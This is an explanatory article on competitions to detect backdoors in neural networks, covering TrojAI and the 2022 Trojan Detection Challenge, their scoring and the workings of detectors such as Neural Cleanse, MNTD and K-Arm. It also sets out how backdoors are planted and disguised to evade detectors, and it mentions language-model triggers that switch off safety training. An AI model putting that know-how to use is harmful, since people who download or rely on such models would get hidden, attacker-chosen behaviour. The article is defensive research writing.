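# Competitions to detect neural backdoors: how they work and what their results show

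## What is a neural backdoor, and what does a detection contest measure?

A neural backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a trained neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a pattern, word or phrase chosen by the attacker, and then it produces the output the attacker picked. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans". Since 2020, a US intelligence research agency and several groups of academics have run public contests in detecting them. The organisers typically plant backdoors in some networks, leave others clean and ask entrants to work out which are which. In some contests, entrants must also find the pattern that triggers the backdoor or repair the network.

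The contests exist because ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders have the easier job. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, cited early work suggesting that standard backdoors may be easy to detect, and later work showing that, in simple cases, an attacker can build one that is practically undetectable.

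### One backdoor in images, one in text

An attacker might want a network that reads handwritten digits to read any digit as an 8 whenever a small patch appears in the corner of the image. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) uses a picture of this kind to explain its contest. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that such an attack is simple. The attacker copies a share of the training images, stamps the patch on the copies, changes their labels to 8 and trains the network on the mixture. The network learns to read digits from the untouched images, and from the stamped ones it learns to output 8 whenever the patch appears.

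Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, using a single bright pixel as the patch. Their networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the stamped images. On ordinary images, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored traffic-sign network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

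Backdoors in text classifiers work in much the same way. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For the trigger, they picked one or two words at random from the vocabulary and inserted them somewhere in the review. The classifiers then gave the attacker's label about 97% of the time, whatever the reviewer had written, while accuracy on normal reviews barely changed (74.5% against 74.7%).

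A backdoor in a chatbot can trigger a whole pattern of behaviour. *Competition Report* (2024) describes backdoors in which a secret string, added to any prompt, makes a language model that otherwise behaves safely give harmful answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes a milder case in which a backdoored language model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product.

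The *trigger* is the input pattern, word or phrase that activates the backdoor, such as the patch, the Post-it note or the odd phrase in the review. The *target*, or payload, is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the target output, and *clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that it gets right. An attacker needs both to be high, because a backdoor that works only half the time is unreliable and people are unlikely to use a network that does its normal job badly. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, rebuilt the digit backdoor with a white square of four by four pixels as the trigger and measured an attack success rate of 99.90%. Clean accuracy was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for the same network without the backdoor.

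Triggers vary in form and in the conditions under which they work. Reese and colleagues report that some triggers in TrojAI's image rounds worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image, or in one colour. Others had no location, such as a filter that gives the whole picture a sepia tone. This variety matters because many detectors rely on the assumption that a trigger is a compact patch.

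A network can also misbehave without a backdoor. It may confuse two classes, or it may be fooled by an adversarial example, an input crafted after training for that purpose. Wang and colleagues distinguish triggers from adversarial changes by whether they work on many images or only one, although some adversarial patterns also work on many. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification. The test team responded by making its networks as accurate, and as robust to adversarial examples, as it reasonably could. This made the contest fairer, but the networks may be more accurate and robust than those a buyer would encounter.

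### What the defender gets to see

The usual threat model has two parties, whom Gu and colleagues call the user and the trainer. The user either pays the trainer to produce a network or downloads one the trainer has already published. A sensible user tests the finished model on held-out examples and accepts it if its accuracy meets an agreed threshold. A backdoored network passes this test because the held-out examples do not contain the trigger and the user doesn't know what trigger to add.

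Retraining the model for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of those carrying the old trigger.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agency behind TrojAI, gives a hypothetical example on its programme page, *TrojAI*. A classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a particular military patch as a civilian. IARPA considers guarding the training data impractical as a general defence, since developers now use vast public datasets and build on models that strangers have put online.

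The contests mostly concern *model-level detection*, which means deciding whether a finished model contains a backdoor without having seen any triggered input. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from screening a training set for poisoned examples and from screening each input as it arrives. In a contest, the defender normally has the model's parameters and often some clean data. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge did not limit the clean data, and wrote in the contest's *FAQ* that they did not consider such limits very relevant or realistic. TrojAI excluded backdoors that an attacker builds into a network's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can check the network's definition against published designs.

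### What a contest can ask for

The simplest task is to decide whether a network has a backdoor. Entrants get a set of labelled networks from which to develop a detector. The detector then scores how likely each network in a second set is to have a backdoor, and the organisers withhold the labels for that set.

A contest can also give entrants networks known to contain backdoors and ask them to work out what the backdoors do. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, one part of the 2022 contest asked entrants to name the target label and scored them by the share of correct answers. In another part, they had to reconstruct the trigger's position and shape, and were scored by the area shared by the guessed and true patches divided by the total area the two covered. With language models, entrants search for text. On CodaLab, which hosted the 2023 challenge, the organisers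 describe models containing hundreds of backdoors whose triggers entrants must discover.

Another task is to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues point out that users may not be able to reject a bad model, for instance when their task is uncommon and nobody else supplies a suitable one. A removal score has to count both how far the attack success rate falls and how much ordinary performance survives, and TrojAI multiplies the two. Reese and colleagues note that cleaning a model that was never infected needlessly makes it worse.

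Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others. A detector may flag a network because of a statistical trace in its parameters without identifying the trigger or showing how to remove the backdoor.

### Three families of detector

In *trigger inversion*, the defender supposes that a label is the target and uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that makes the network assign every clean image to it. Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, repeats this search for each label. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern overwrites each pixel, so that an image *x* becomes (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ. The search minimises the classification error towards the supposed target plus a penalty on the size of the mask, and it adjusts the penalty so that more than 99% of the clean images are still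 classified as the target. Every label in a clean network requires a fairly large change, but a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label, which therefore requires a much smaller change.

Neural Cleanse flags a label when its mask is so far below the median size that its anomaly index exceeds 2. Suppose that nine labels of the digit network need masks of 70 to 110 pixels, in steps of five, and that the 8 needs only 12. The median of the ten sizes is 87.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which gives about 18.5. The 8 lies 75.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 75.5 / 18.5, or about 4.1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all six infected networks had an index above 3 and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The basic method relies on the trigger being small, working on nearly any image and affecting only a minority of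 labels. It is also slow, taking 5.2 hours on one graphics card for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, although stopping the search early cut that to 1.3 hours.

A *meta-network* is a classifier that takes other networks as its input. The best-known example is MNTD, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection, by Xu and colleagues. They trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones, varying the triggers at random in shape, position, transparency and target. They fed ten inputs to each network and joined the outputs into one list (100 numbers for a digit classifier), from which a small two-layer classifier learned to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The ten inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the classifier to make the outputs as informative as possible. After that, the defender only has to query the suspect model and doesn't need to look inside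 it. However, much of the method's accuracy depends on the labelled backdoored networks. When Xu and colleagues trained a version on clean networks alone, it did no better than chance in some of their tests.

*Weight analysis* looks for a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running any inputs. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the defender computes numerical features of the parameters, such as the mean, the extremes and the norms of each layer or the singular values of its weight matrix, and gives them to a standard classifier. One variant sorts the weights first, because two equivalent networks may list their hidden units in different orders. Weight analysis is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. It is easier if the suspect model began as a known public model, since the defender can subtract the original weights and look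 at what changed. In very large networks, a backdoor's traces tend to be hard to detect because there are so many parameters that the main task does not need. Weight analysis overlaps with meta-networks, since it too usually involves training a classifier on labelled models, but it uses a model's parameters where MNTD uses its outputs.

### Two scores, worked by hand

The 2022 challenge ranked detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the quantity has a simple reading, which Mazeika and colleagues give: it is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Ranking at random gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (Some contests print the same number as a percentage.)

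Say a detector gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one.

| Backdoored model's score | Against clean 0.7 | Against clean 0.3 | Against clean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.8 | right | right | right |
| 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would not change it. It also doesn't set the cut-off between "infected" and "clean", which anyone using the detector has to choose. With a cut-off of 0.5, this detector misses one infected model and wrongly flags one clean one, so it classifies four out of six correctly.

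Cross-entropy treats the detector's score for each model as the probability *p* that the model is infected. The probability it gave to the truth is therefore *p* if the model is infected and 1 − *p* if it is clean. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that number, and the final score is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 on every model, so it scores 0.693 overall without distinguishing infected models from clean ones. The six-model detector above gets penalties of 0.105, 0.223 and 0.916 on the infected models and 1.204, 0.357 and 0.223 on the clean ones. Its average is 0.505, somewhat better than always answering 0.5.

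Suppose a second detector gives the infected models probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the clean ones 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94. It ranks every infected model above every clean one, so its AUROC is 1. But it also rates the three clean models as almost certainly infected, which produces losses of 3.219, 2.996 and 2.813. Its average loss over all six models is 1.51, more than twice that of a detector that always gives 0.5. A few confident mistakes can similarly raise the average loss of an otherwise good detector. The loss on a clean model is 2.3 if the detector gives it 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at exactly 1.

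TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main score, which caused practical problems. Reese and colleagues recall that the early detectors were reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often they were right. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting those probabilities, and learned to clip them so that none came too close to 0 or 1. The programme eventually made AUROC its main score. Cross-entropy results from early rounds and AUROC results from later ones therefore measure different things, and neither can be converted into the other.

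### The main contests

TrojAI is a funded research programme whose contracted teams compete on a public leaderboard, which outsiders can also enter. The other contests ran at academic conferences, two at NeurIPS and two at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The prize figure for the 2022 challenge comes from its official site. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* lists $30,000 for the successor to that challenge. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes a separate track in the 2023 challenge on getting a model to behave badly when it had been trained not to. The figure for the contest on image networks comes from *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*.

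| Contest | Organiser | Year | Task | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | IARPA, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology running the tests | 2020–2024 | Say whether a finished model is infected; in late rounds, remove the backdoor | Research funding for contracted teams |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Mantas Mazeika and co-organisers, at NeurIPS | 2022 | Detect backdoors, name the target, reconstruct the trigger, build backdoors that evade detection | $50,000 |
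| Trojan Detection Challenge, LLM Edition | Mantas Mazeika and co-organisers, at NeurIPS | 2023 | Find the triggers in a language model | $30,000 |
| CNN Interpretability Competition | Researchers at MIT, at SaTML | 2023–2024 | Help people recognise the triggers in an image network | $8,000 |
| Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs | ETH Zurich and others, at SaTML | 2024 | Find the secret string that switches off a language model's safety training | – |

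## How was the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge set up, and what were its results?

According to its home page, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge asked how hard it is to detect backdoors built to escape detection. Mazeika and colleagues note that by then, published detectors often scored above 90% AUROC on existing attacks, but few researchers had studied backdoors designed to be hard to detect.

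The organisers were concerned about two problems. The first was that a user who downloads a model from a public library might get one with a backdoor. The second was that future AI systems might behave well only until they have enough power to stop doing so. The organisers considered backdoors the closest existing analogue to this second problem, and hoped that tools for finding hidden behaviour in today's networks would help with it.

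Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the $50,000 in prizes. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page, first place in detection was worth $10,000. First place was worth $5,000 in each of the two analysis tracks, where entrants had to name a backdoor's target or locate its trigger. To collect the money, a winning team had to give the organisers its method, code and models. In another track, entrants had to build evasive backdoors, and a short final round then tested the detectors against one of the winning designs.

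### How the organisers made the networks

Entrants wrote programs to classify neural networks, rather than images or text as in most machine-learning contests. The organisers therefore had to train 8,000 networks for the detection track, the two analysis tracks and the final round. Together, these networks took up more than 60 gigabytes.

The organizers trained networks on four standard image collections. They used five-layer convolutional networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and deeper Wide Residual Networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, they used Vision Transformers, which cut an image into tiles and process the tiles as a sequence.

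Each infected network had its own randomly chosen trigger and target label. In the detection track, half of the triggers were rectangular patches of random black and white pixels, with a different size and position for each network. Each of the others was a fixed pattern of random noise blended into the whole image.

To make the backdoors hard to find, the organisers changed the usual training method in two ways. An attacker normally trains a backdoored network from scratch on poisoned data. The organisers instead started with a trained clean network and fine-tuned it to add the backdoor. During fine-tuning, they also added penalties that grew as the network became less like clean ones, so that it would learn the backdoor while staying as similar to them as possible.

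The other change was to make each backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Ordinary backdoors can often be activated by a patch that merely resembles the trigger. A defender can easily test for this by pasting random triggers onto many images, averaging the network's predicted probabilities and checking whether the average is concentrated on one label. The organisers included this test among their own detectors.

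If a clean digit network spreads its predictions evenly over the ten digits, the entropy of its average prediction, a measure of how spread out that average is, is ln 10, or 2.30. If such a network has a sloppy backdoor that random patches set off half the time, the target label gets 55% of the average and every other label gets 5%. The entropy then falls to 1.68, which distinguishes the network from a clean one. To defeat this test, the organisers trained their infected networks to behave normally when given a wrong trigger.

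For the detection track, the organisers made 3,000 networks, half of them infected, and divided them equally into training, validation and test sets. Each set was split evenly among the four image collections. The training set therefore had 250 labelled MNIST networks, 125 clean and 125 infected, with each type of trigger in about 62 of the infected ones. The two analysis tracks had 2,000 networks each, all infected, with 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The trigger-location track used only coloured patches as triggers.

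### The two phases of the contest

The validation phase opened on 19 July 2022. Entrants could submit predictions for the validation networks five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A team could make about 450 submissions over three months, enough to tune a detector to the quirks of that set. The organisers did not use these scores for the final ranking.

A separate test phase, which began on 17 October and lasted a week, determined the ranking. Mazeika set out the terms in *Test phase has started* (2022), a notice on the contest's forum. Each team had five submissions in total, and the best one counted. The scores stayed hidden, so a team could submit five versions of its detector but could not use the score from one to improve the next. When one entrant asked for more time, Mazeika reopened the test for a few hours, then withdrew the extension after other teams objected.

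Throughout the competition, entrants could use the weights and gradients of every network, including those in the test set, as Mazeika confirmed in a reply to mrsarthakgupta's *Level of access to the models in the train/test datasets* (2022). Entrants downloaded the test networks and ran their detectors on their own machines. In TrojAI, by contrast, entrants submit a detector and a server runs it on the test models, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

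Entrants had all the test networks at once. pavel.pleskov (2022), in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*, asked whether they could learn from the unlabelled networks as well, and Mazeika said yes. A team could sort the test networks into clusters, or let its detector guess their labels and then retrain on the guesses. Both methods require a large batch of suspect models from the same source, with plenty of infected ones among them. Few real defenders would have such a batch, and someone checking a single downloaded model can't use either method.

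An entrant almost immediately found a loophole in the validation networks for the detection track. On 20 July, in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), Mazeika announced the loophole and said that the organisers would replace the networks. He also added a rule against using discrepancies that the organisers had overlooked and could easily fix. One of his examples was a counter, stored in some networks, of how many batches of data they have processed in training. The count might well differ between a network trained once and one trained again to add a backdoor, but it has nothing to do with how the backdoor works.

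The new rule still allowed entrants to use anything derived from a network's trained parameters. This was workable for a contest, but it did not separate evidence of a backdoor from evidence of how the organisers had made one. For example, if the extra training left a statistical mark on the weights, entrants could use it.

### The ban on training more networks

The organisers gave entrants labelled networks made by the same process as the test networks. Entrants could modify these networks and combine data from different tracks, but they could not train new networks from scratch. To enforce this rule, the organisers relied mainly on teams to certify that they had followed it, and checked the winners' code by hand.

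The rule was meant to limit the advantage of teams with more money for computing. Meta-networks improve with more examples, and Xu and colleagues had trained 4,096 networks to build theirs. Without the ban, a team with a large computing cluster could have used the organisers' recipe to produce thousands more labelled networks, and the contest would have partly tested who had the most hardware. Instead, every team started from the same 250 examples for each image collection. The organisers also offered student teams $100 grants for computing.

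The ban on training practice models had mixed effects on the contest's realism. It made the contest harder than real defense in one respect, because a security team can train as many practice models as it can afford.

But a defender who trains practice models has to guess the attacker's type of trigger, training procedure, and any steps taken to disguise the result. If the guess is wrong, the detector learns to recognise the wrong thing. Entrants in 2022 didn't have to guess, because the organisers gave them 500 labelled infected networks and tested them on 500 more made by the same methods. This helped entrants much more than the ban hindered them, and it makes the detection scores hard to apply to an attacker whose methods are unknown.

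The organisers offered a $500 prize, one-twentieth of the first prize for detection, for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks.

### The results

The table gives the three best teams in each track and the organisers' baselines, existing detectors that entrants had to beat. Neural Cleanse is a trigger-inversion method, and MNTD is a meta-network. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for individual neurons that react abnormally when the defender stimulates them. All figures are percentages from Mazeika and colleagues.

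| | Detection (AUROC) | Naming the target (accuracy) | Locating the trigger (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 99.98 (Exness) | 98.6 (HRI) | 28.4 (HRI) |
| Second place | 99.96 (QCRI) | 96.2 (PurdueRutgers) | 28.1 (PurdueRutgers) |
| Third place | 99.5 (HRI) | 95.5 (Exness) | 11.1 (Exness) |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 55.7 | 6.6 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 41.6 | – |

The winning detector was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 99.98%. The test set had 500 infected and 500 clean networks, which form 250,000 infected-clean pairs. This AUROC means that the detector put only about 50 of those pairs in the wrong order. Neural Cleanse, the best baseline, got nearly 66,000 wrong.

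Identifying the target label went almost as well. The winning method found the right label for 986 of the 1,000 test networks, and Neural Cleanse found it for 557. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time, because two of the image datasets have ten labels and the other two have 43 and 100. Even the weakest baseline, at 28.6%, was well above chance.

The organisers scored predicted trigger locations by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 100%, and patches that do not overlap score 0%.

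When the patch is small, even small errors in position lower the IoU sharply. If the true trigger is a 6 × 6 pixel square, a guess could be the same size but two pixels too far right and two pixels too low. The squares would share 4 × 4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so the IoU would be 16/56, or 28.6%. That is close to the winner's average, although most people would call the guess nearly right. A guess one pixel too far right and one pixel too low would get only 53%.

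Although the winning method averaged 28.4%, Mazeika and colleagues report that its predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time, whereas MNTD's often missed it altogether. The baselines were close to useless here. Their scores in the table, 5.5% and 6.6%, are not far above the 3.5% that marking an entire 32-by-32-pixel image as the trigger would score on a six-by-six patch.

### Why detectors found the backdoor but not the trigger

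HRI came first both in naming the target, with 98.6%, and in locating the trigger, with 28.4%. The low trigger score is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of skill, and the strictness of intersection over union (IoU) only partly explains it.

The difference is partly due to the number of possible answers in each task. Detection has two, naming the target has 10 to 100, and locating a rectangular patch in a 32-by-32 image has 278,784. Near misses earned partial credit, but methods that learn from examples had only 125 labelled networks for each image collection, so most of the possible rectangles never appeared in training.

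A detector can also succeed using information unrelated to the trigger's location. Huster and colleagues showed this by later applying a very simple weight analysis to the 2022 networks. They sorted the weights in each layer by value, kept the most informative entries and fitted a linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

On this data it reached an AUROC of 0.87 for the MNIST networks, 1.0 for both CIFAR collections and 0.90 for the traffic signs. Without the sorting, it scored 0.54 for MNIST and 0.44 for the traffic signs, no better than chance. Sorting mattered so much because the organisers had trained their networks from random starting points, so the hidden units had no common order.

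Sorting also discards the information about which weight connects to what, leaving only how many large, small and middling weights each layer contains. A classifier can apparently tell from this that somebody has tampered with a network, but not where the trigger is located. Huster and colleagues had no labels for the test networks and measured their method on held-out parts of the training set, so their figures should not be ranked against the leaderboard scores. The winning team in the detection track also used summary statistics of the parameters.

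A defender generally needs trigger inversion to find the trigger itself, and the organisers had made this difficult. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger by following small changes in the network's output. When a network has been trained to respond only to the exact trigger, its output probably changes little until the candidate is already close.

Mazeika and colleagues also raise the possibility that perfect overlap is unachievable. Earlier research found that an attacker who plants one trigger can accidentally create others that also work. A method that finds one of these has found a real weakness, but scores nothing if the patch is in the wrong place. The organisers think that their training against wrong triggers reduced this problem enough to make the task well defined. If they are right, most of the missing 70 points were lost because methods failed to identify the planted trigger.

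The gap matters because a user with only a suspicion score has to trust the detector, while a user who knows the trigger can stamp it on a few images and watch the network fail.

### How the organisers read the results, and how far they reach

Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that entrants did so well where the baselines had done badly. They concluded that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be caught by a new one. They also considered the success of simple weight statistics good news for defenders, since it suggests that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the parameters.

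The first conclusion is well supported, because one counterexample is enough to show that evading three known detectors does not guarantee evading a fourth. The second depends much more on the particular networks in the contest.

The gap between the winners and the baselines is partly due to how the competition was set up. The organisers designed their backdoors to be hard for detectors like the baselines, and checked that such detectors did substantially worse on them. Entrants also had 1,000 labelled examples and three months to work, whereas Neural Cleanse examines one network at a time and doesn't learn from labelled examples.

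The baseline figures are somewhat uncertain. In *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), Mazeika wrote that the organisers had made their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to fit the contest's networks, and had not yet asked the original developers to check either. MNTD's score had also dropped by 9 points when the organisers replaced the validation set in July, a large change for two sets of 1,000 networks made to the same specification. Mazeika suspected random variation in the triggers and targets. These problems could not account for a gap of 26 points, but differences of a few points between the baselines mean little.

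A more serious limitation is that the test was narrow. The networks were small image classifiers. The infected ones had two types of trigger, both made of random pixels, and every backdoor sent all images to a single label. One team of organisers made all the networks, both labelled and test, with the same fine-tuning procedure. The final round changed the procedure, though only for MNIST. Near-perfect scores under these conditions show that the organisers' method of disguising backdoors did not work against people who had hundreds of examples of it, but not whether the same detectors would find a backdoor planted in another way.

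Most of the winning entries used different techniques for different image datasets and types of network. Mazeika and colleagues leave it to later research whether a single detector could do as well. They left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors in them. They thought this did not reduce the contest's academic value, since some detection methods developed for images had already proved useful on text.

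## How did the winning detectors work, and what were they detecting?

The winners of the 2022 challenge used two main methods. Some computed numbers from a network's parameters and gave them to a classifier, while others used optimisation to search for the trigger. Because most winning teams switched methods between image collections, a leaderboard score such as Exness's 99.98% covers several detectors and does not show how well each would do alone.

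### Classifiers that work on the parameters

The trading company Exness entered a team of three employees. One of them, Pavel Pleskov, recalls in Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) that they found three different approaches during the four-month competition, the second and third after rivals had caught up. They ran all their experiments on a computer on his balcony.

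According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team calculated simple summary statistics for each layer's parameters (a mean or standard deviation would be typical), joined them into one list per network and trained simple regression models on the lists. An image network can have millions of parameters, but entrants had only 250 labelled networks for each image collection, so a classifier trained on all the parameters would find many differences that were there by chance. Using only a few numbers per layer greatly reduces that risk.

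This approach did well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Mazeika and colleagues do not say it did well on the traffic-sign networks, and they mention that Exness also used trigger inversion for part of its work.

A team from Indiana University Bloomington gave the parameters themselves to a deep time-series classifier, a type of neural network normally used on data such as heart traces and sensor readings. It learns which patterns in a long sequence of numbers go with which label. Here, a parameter's position in the network was used in place of time. The team did not have to decide in advance which statistics mattered, and it scored 100% in the final round, which used only MNIST networks.

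### How K-Arm divides its search

The PurdueRutgers team, which came second both in naming the target and in locating the trigger, combined two trigger-inversion methods, PixelBackdoor and K-Arm. PixelBackdoor, which Tao, Shen and colleagues presented in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), is meant to improve the optimisation itself. K-Arm is a way to divide limited computing time among the possible targets.

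Neural Cleanse's label-by-label search is slow when there are many labels, and much slower if the backdoor may affect only one class of image, because the defender then has to search every pair of classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish a TrojAI network with 23 classes in 15 hours. They also tested a shortcut on the first four TrojAI rounds, searching briefly for every label and continuing with only the most promising few. It gave the right verdict on only 58% of networks on average, because the true target often looks unpromising at first.

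K-Arm is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" in K-Arm is a search for a trigger that sends images of one class, or of all classes, to a particular target label. A network with *N* classes has *N* arms of the all-class kind and *N*(*N* − 1) for pairs of classes, or *N*² altogether. The method has four stages:

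1. **Pre-screening.** K-Arm runs clean images through the network and drops the unpromising arms. A label survives as an all-class target if its raw output score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images. The idea is that an attacker who relabels stamped pictures of every class also teaches the network to associate the ordinary contents of those pictures with the target. On a network with 1,000 classes, this step cut the all-class arms from 1,000 to 20.
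2. **Warm-up.** Every remaining arm gets two rounds of optimisation. A round succeeds when the optimiser finds a smaller trigger than before that still sends at least 99% of the images to the target. It fails after ten passes through the data.
3. **Selection.** In each later round, K-Arm picks one arm to continue. It takes the arm with the best score about 70% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that a target it has overlooked gets another chance.
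4. **Verdict.** The search ends when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out. For TrojAI networks, a trigger whose mask values add up to less than 300 counts as a backdoor.

The score that guides the selection is

*A* = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

where "first size" is the size of the first working trigger for that arm. (Shen and colleagues print the two sizes in the opposite order, but their explanation makes it clear that a shrinking trigger should raise the score.) Say that after 100 seconds each, one label's trigger has shrunk from 20,000 to 10,000 and another's from 6,000 to 5,000. The scores are 100 + 10 = 110 and 10 + 20 = 30, so K-Arm continues with the first label even though its trigger is twice as big. If that trigger is down to 400 after 1,000 seconds, its score is about 20 + 250 = 270, and nearly all of it now comes from the small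 size.

Shen and colleagues tracked 100 infected networks from each of the four TrojAI rounds. The true target had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of them after the warm-up, but in about 90% by the end of the search.

K-Arm also tests whether a trigger it finds merely reflects a natural similarity between two classes. If two traffic signs look alike, a small change can turn either one into the other, and a trigger search will find that change even in a clean network. A backdoor from one class to another usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and divides one score by the other. A large difference between the scores suggests a backdoor. In TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, this test raised accuracy from 78% to 89% and the average time per network from 138 to 278 seconds. Neural Cleanse reached 57% accuracy and took about nine hours.

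The test probably does not catch every accidental trigger. Tao and colleagues give the example of a face dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. A model trained on it may identify anyone wearing those glasses as that person, with no equally small change that makes it identify that person as someone else.

The 2022 challenge was easy in one way for a method like this. Every backdoor sent all images to a single label, so a defender needed at most 100 arms and could ignore pairs of source and target labels.

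### A linear classifier for several contests

The linear classifier that Huster and colleagues later ran on the 2022 networks is simpler than any of these methods. It lines up a model's parameters in one long vector *x* and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

Ordinary logistic regression, trained on labelled models, sets the coefficients *w* and the offset *b*. Most of the work is preparing *x*. *T*ⱼ denotes the model's *j*-th tensor, which is one block of parameters, such as a layer's weight matrix.

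- **Subtract a reference.** If all the models started from the same public model, the detector replaces *T*ⱼ by *T*ⱼ − *T*ⱼ(reference), which leaves only what the later training changed.
- **Normalise.** It divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries.
- **Sort.** It arranges the entries of each tensor from smallest to largest.
- **Select tensors.** It trains a separate classifier on each tensor and keeps the 25 that do best on models held out from training. Otherwise a huge tensor could crowd out a small one that holds better evidence.
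- **Select weights.** It uses each single weight *k* as a detector, computes its AUROC and keeps the 1,000 weights with the largest σₖ = |AUROCₖ − 0.5|. A weight with an AUROC of 0.3 is as useful as one with 0.7, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient.

Huster and colleagues tried several combinations of these steps. Subtracting a reference has no effect on its own, because it shifts every model by the same amount and a flat boundary between clean and backdoored models can shift with them. It helps when combined with normalising, which then rescales the changes from the reference instead of the original weights. In TrojAI's round 15, on models that answer questions about a text, subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97.

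Selecting weights one at a time is risky when there are few models to learn from. With 225 training networks, a million weights that had nothing to do with backdoors would include some with an AUROC of around 0.69 by chance. Testing on held-out models guards against mistaking these for real signals. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 training models. In TrojAI's round 9 it had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly.

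Sorting the weights removes the effect of the hidden units' arbitrary order. For example, a layer might have two units with incoming weights (0.2, −0.7) and (0.9, 0.1). Swapping the units, together with their outgoing connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but changes the list of weights from (0.2, −0.7, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, −0.7). Sorting turns both lists into (−0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9). Without this step, the detector would compare weights that have unrelated functions.

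The table shows the AUROC that Huster and colleagues measured with and without sorting.

| Networks | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, MNIST | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge, GTSRB traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | shared model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
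| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | shared model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, Vision Transformer | shared model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the results worse in round 11, where all the models of one architecture had started from the same public model. Their units were already in roughly the same order, so sorting only threw away useful information.

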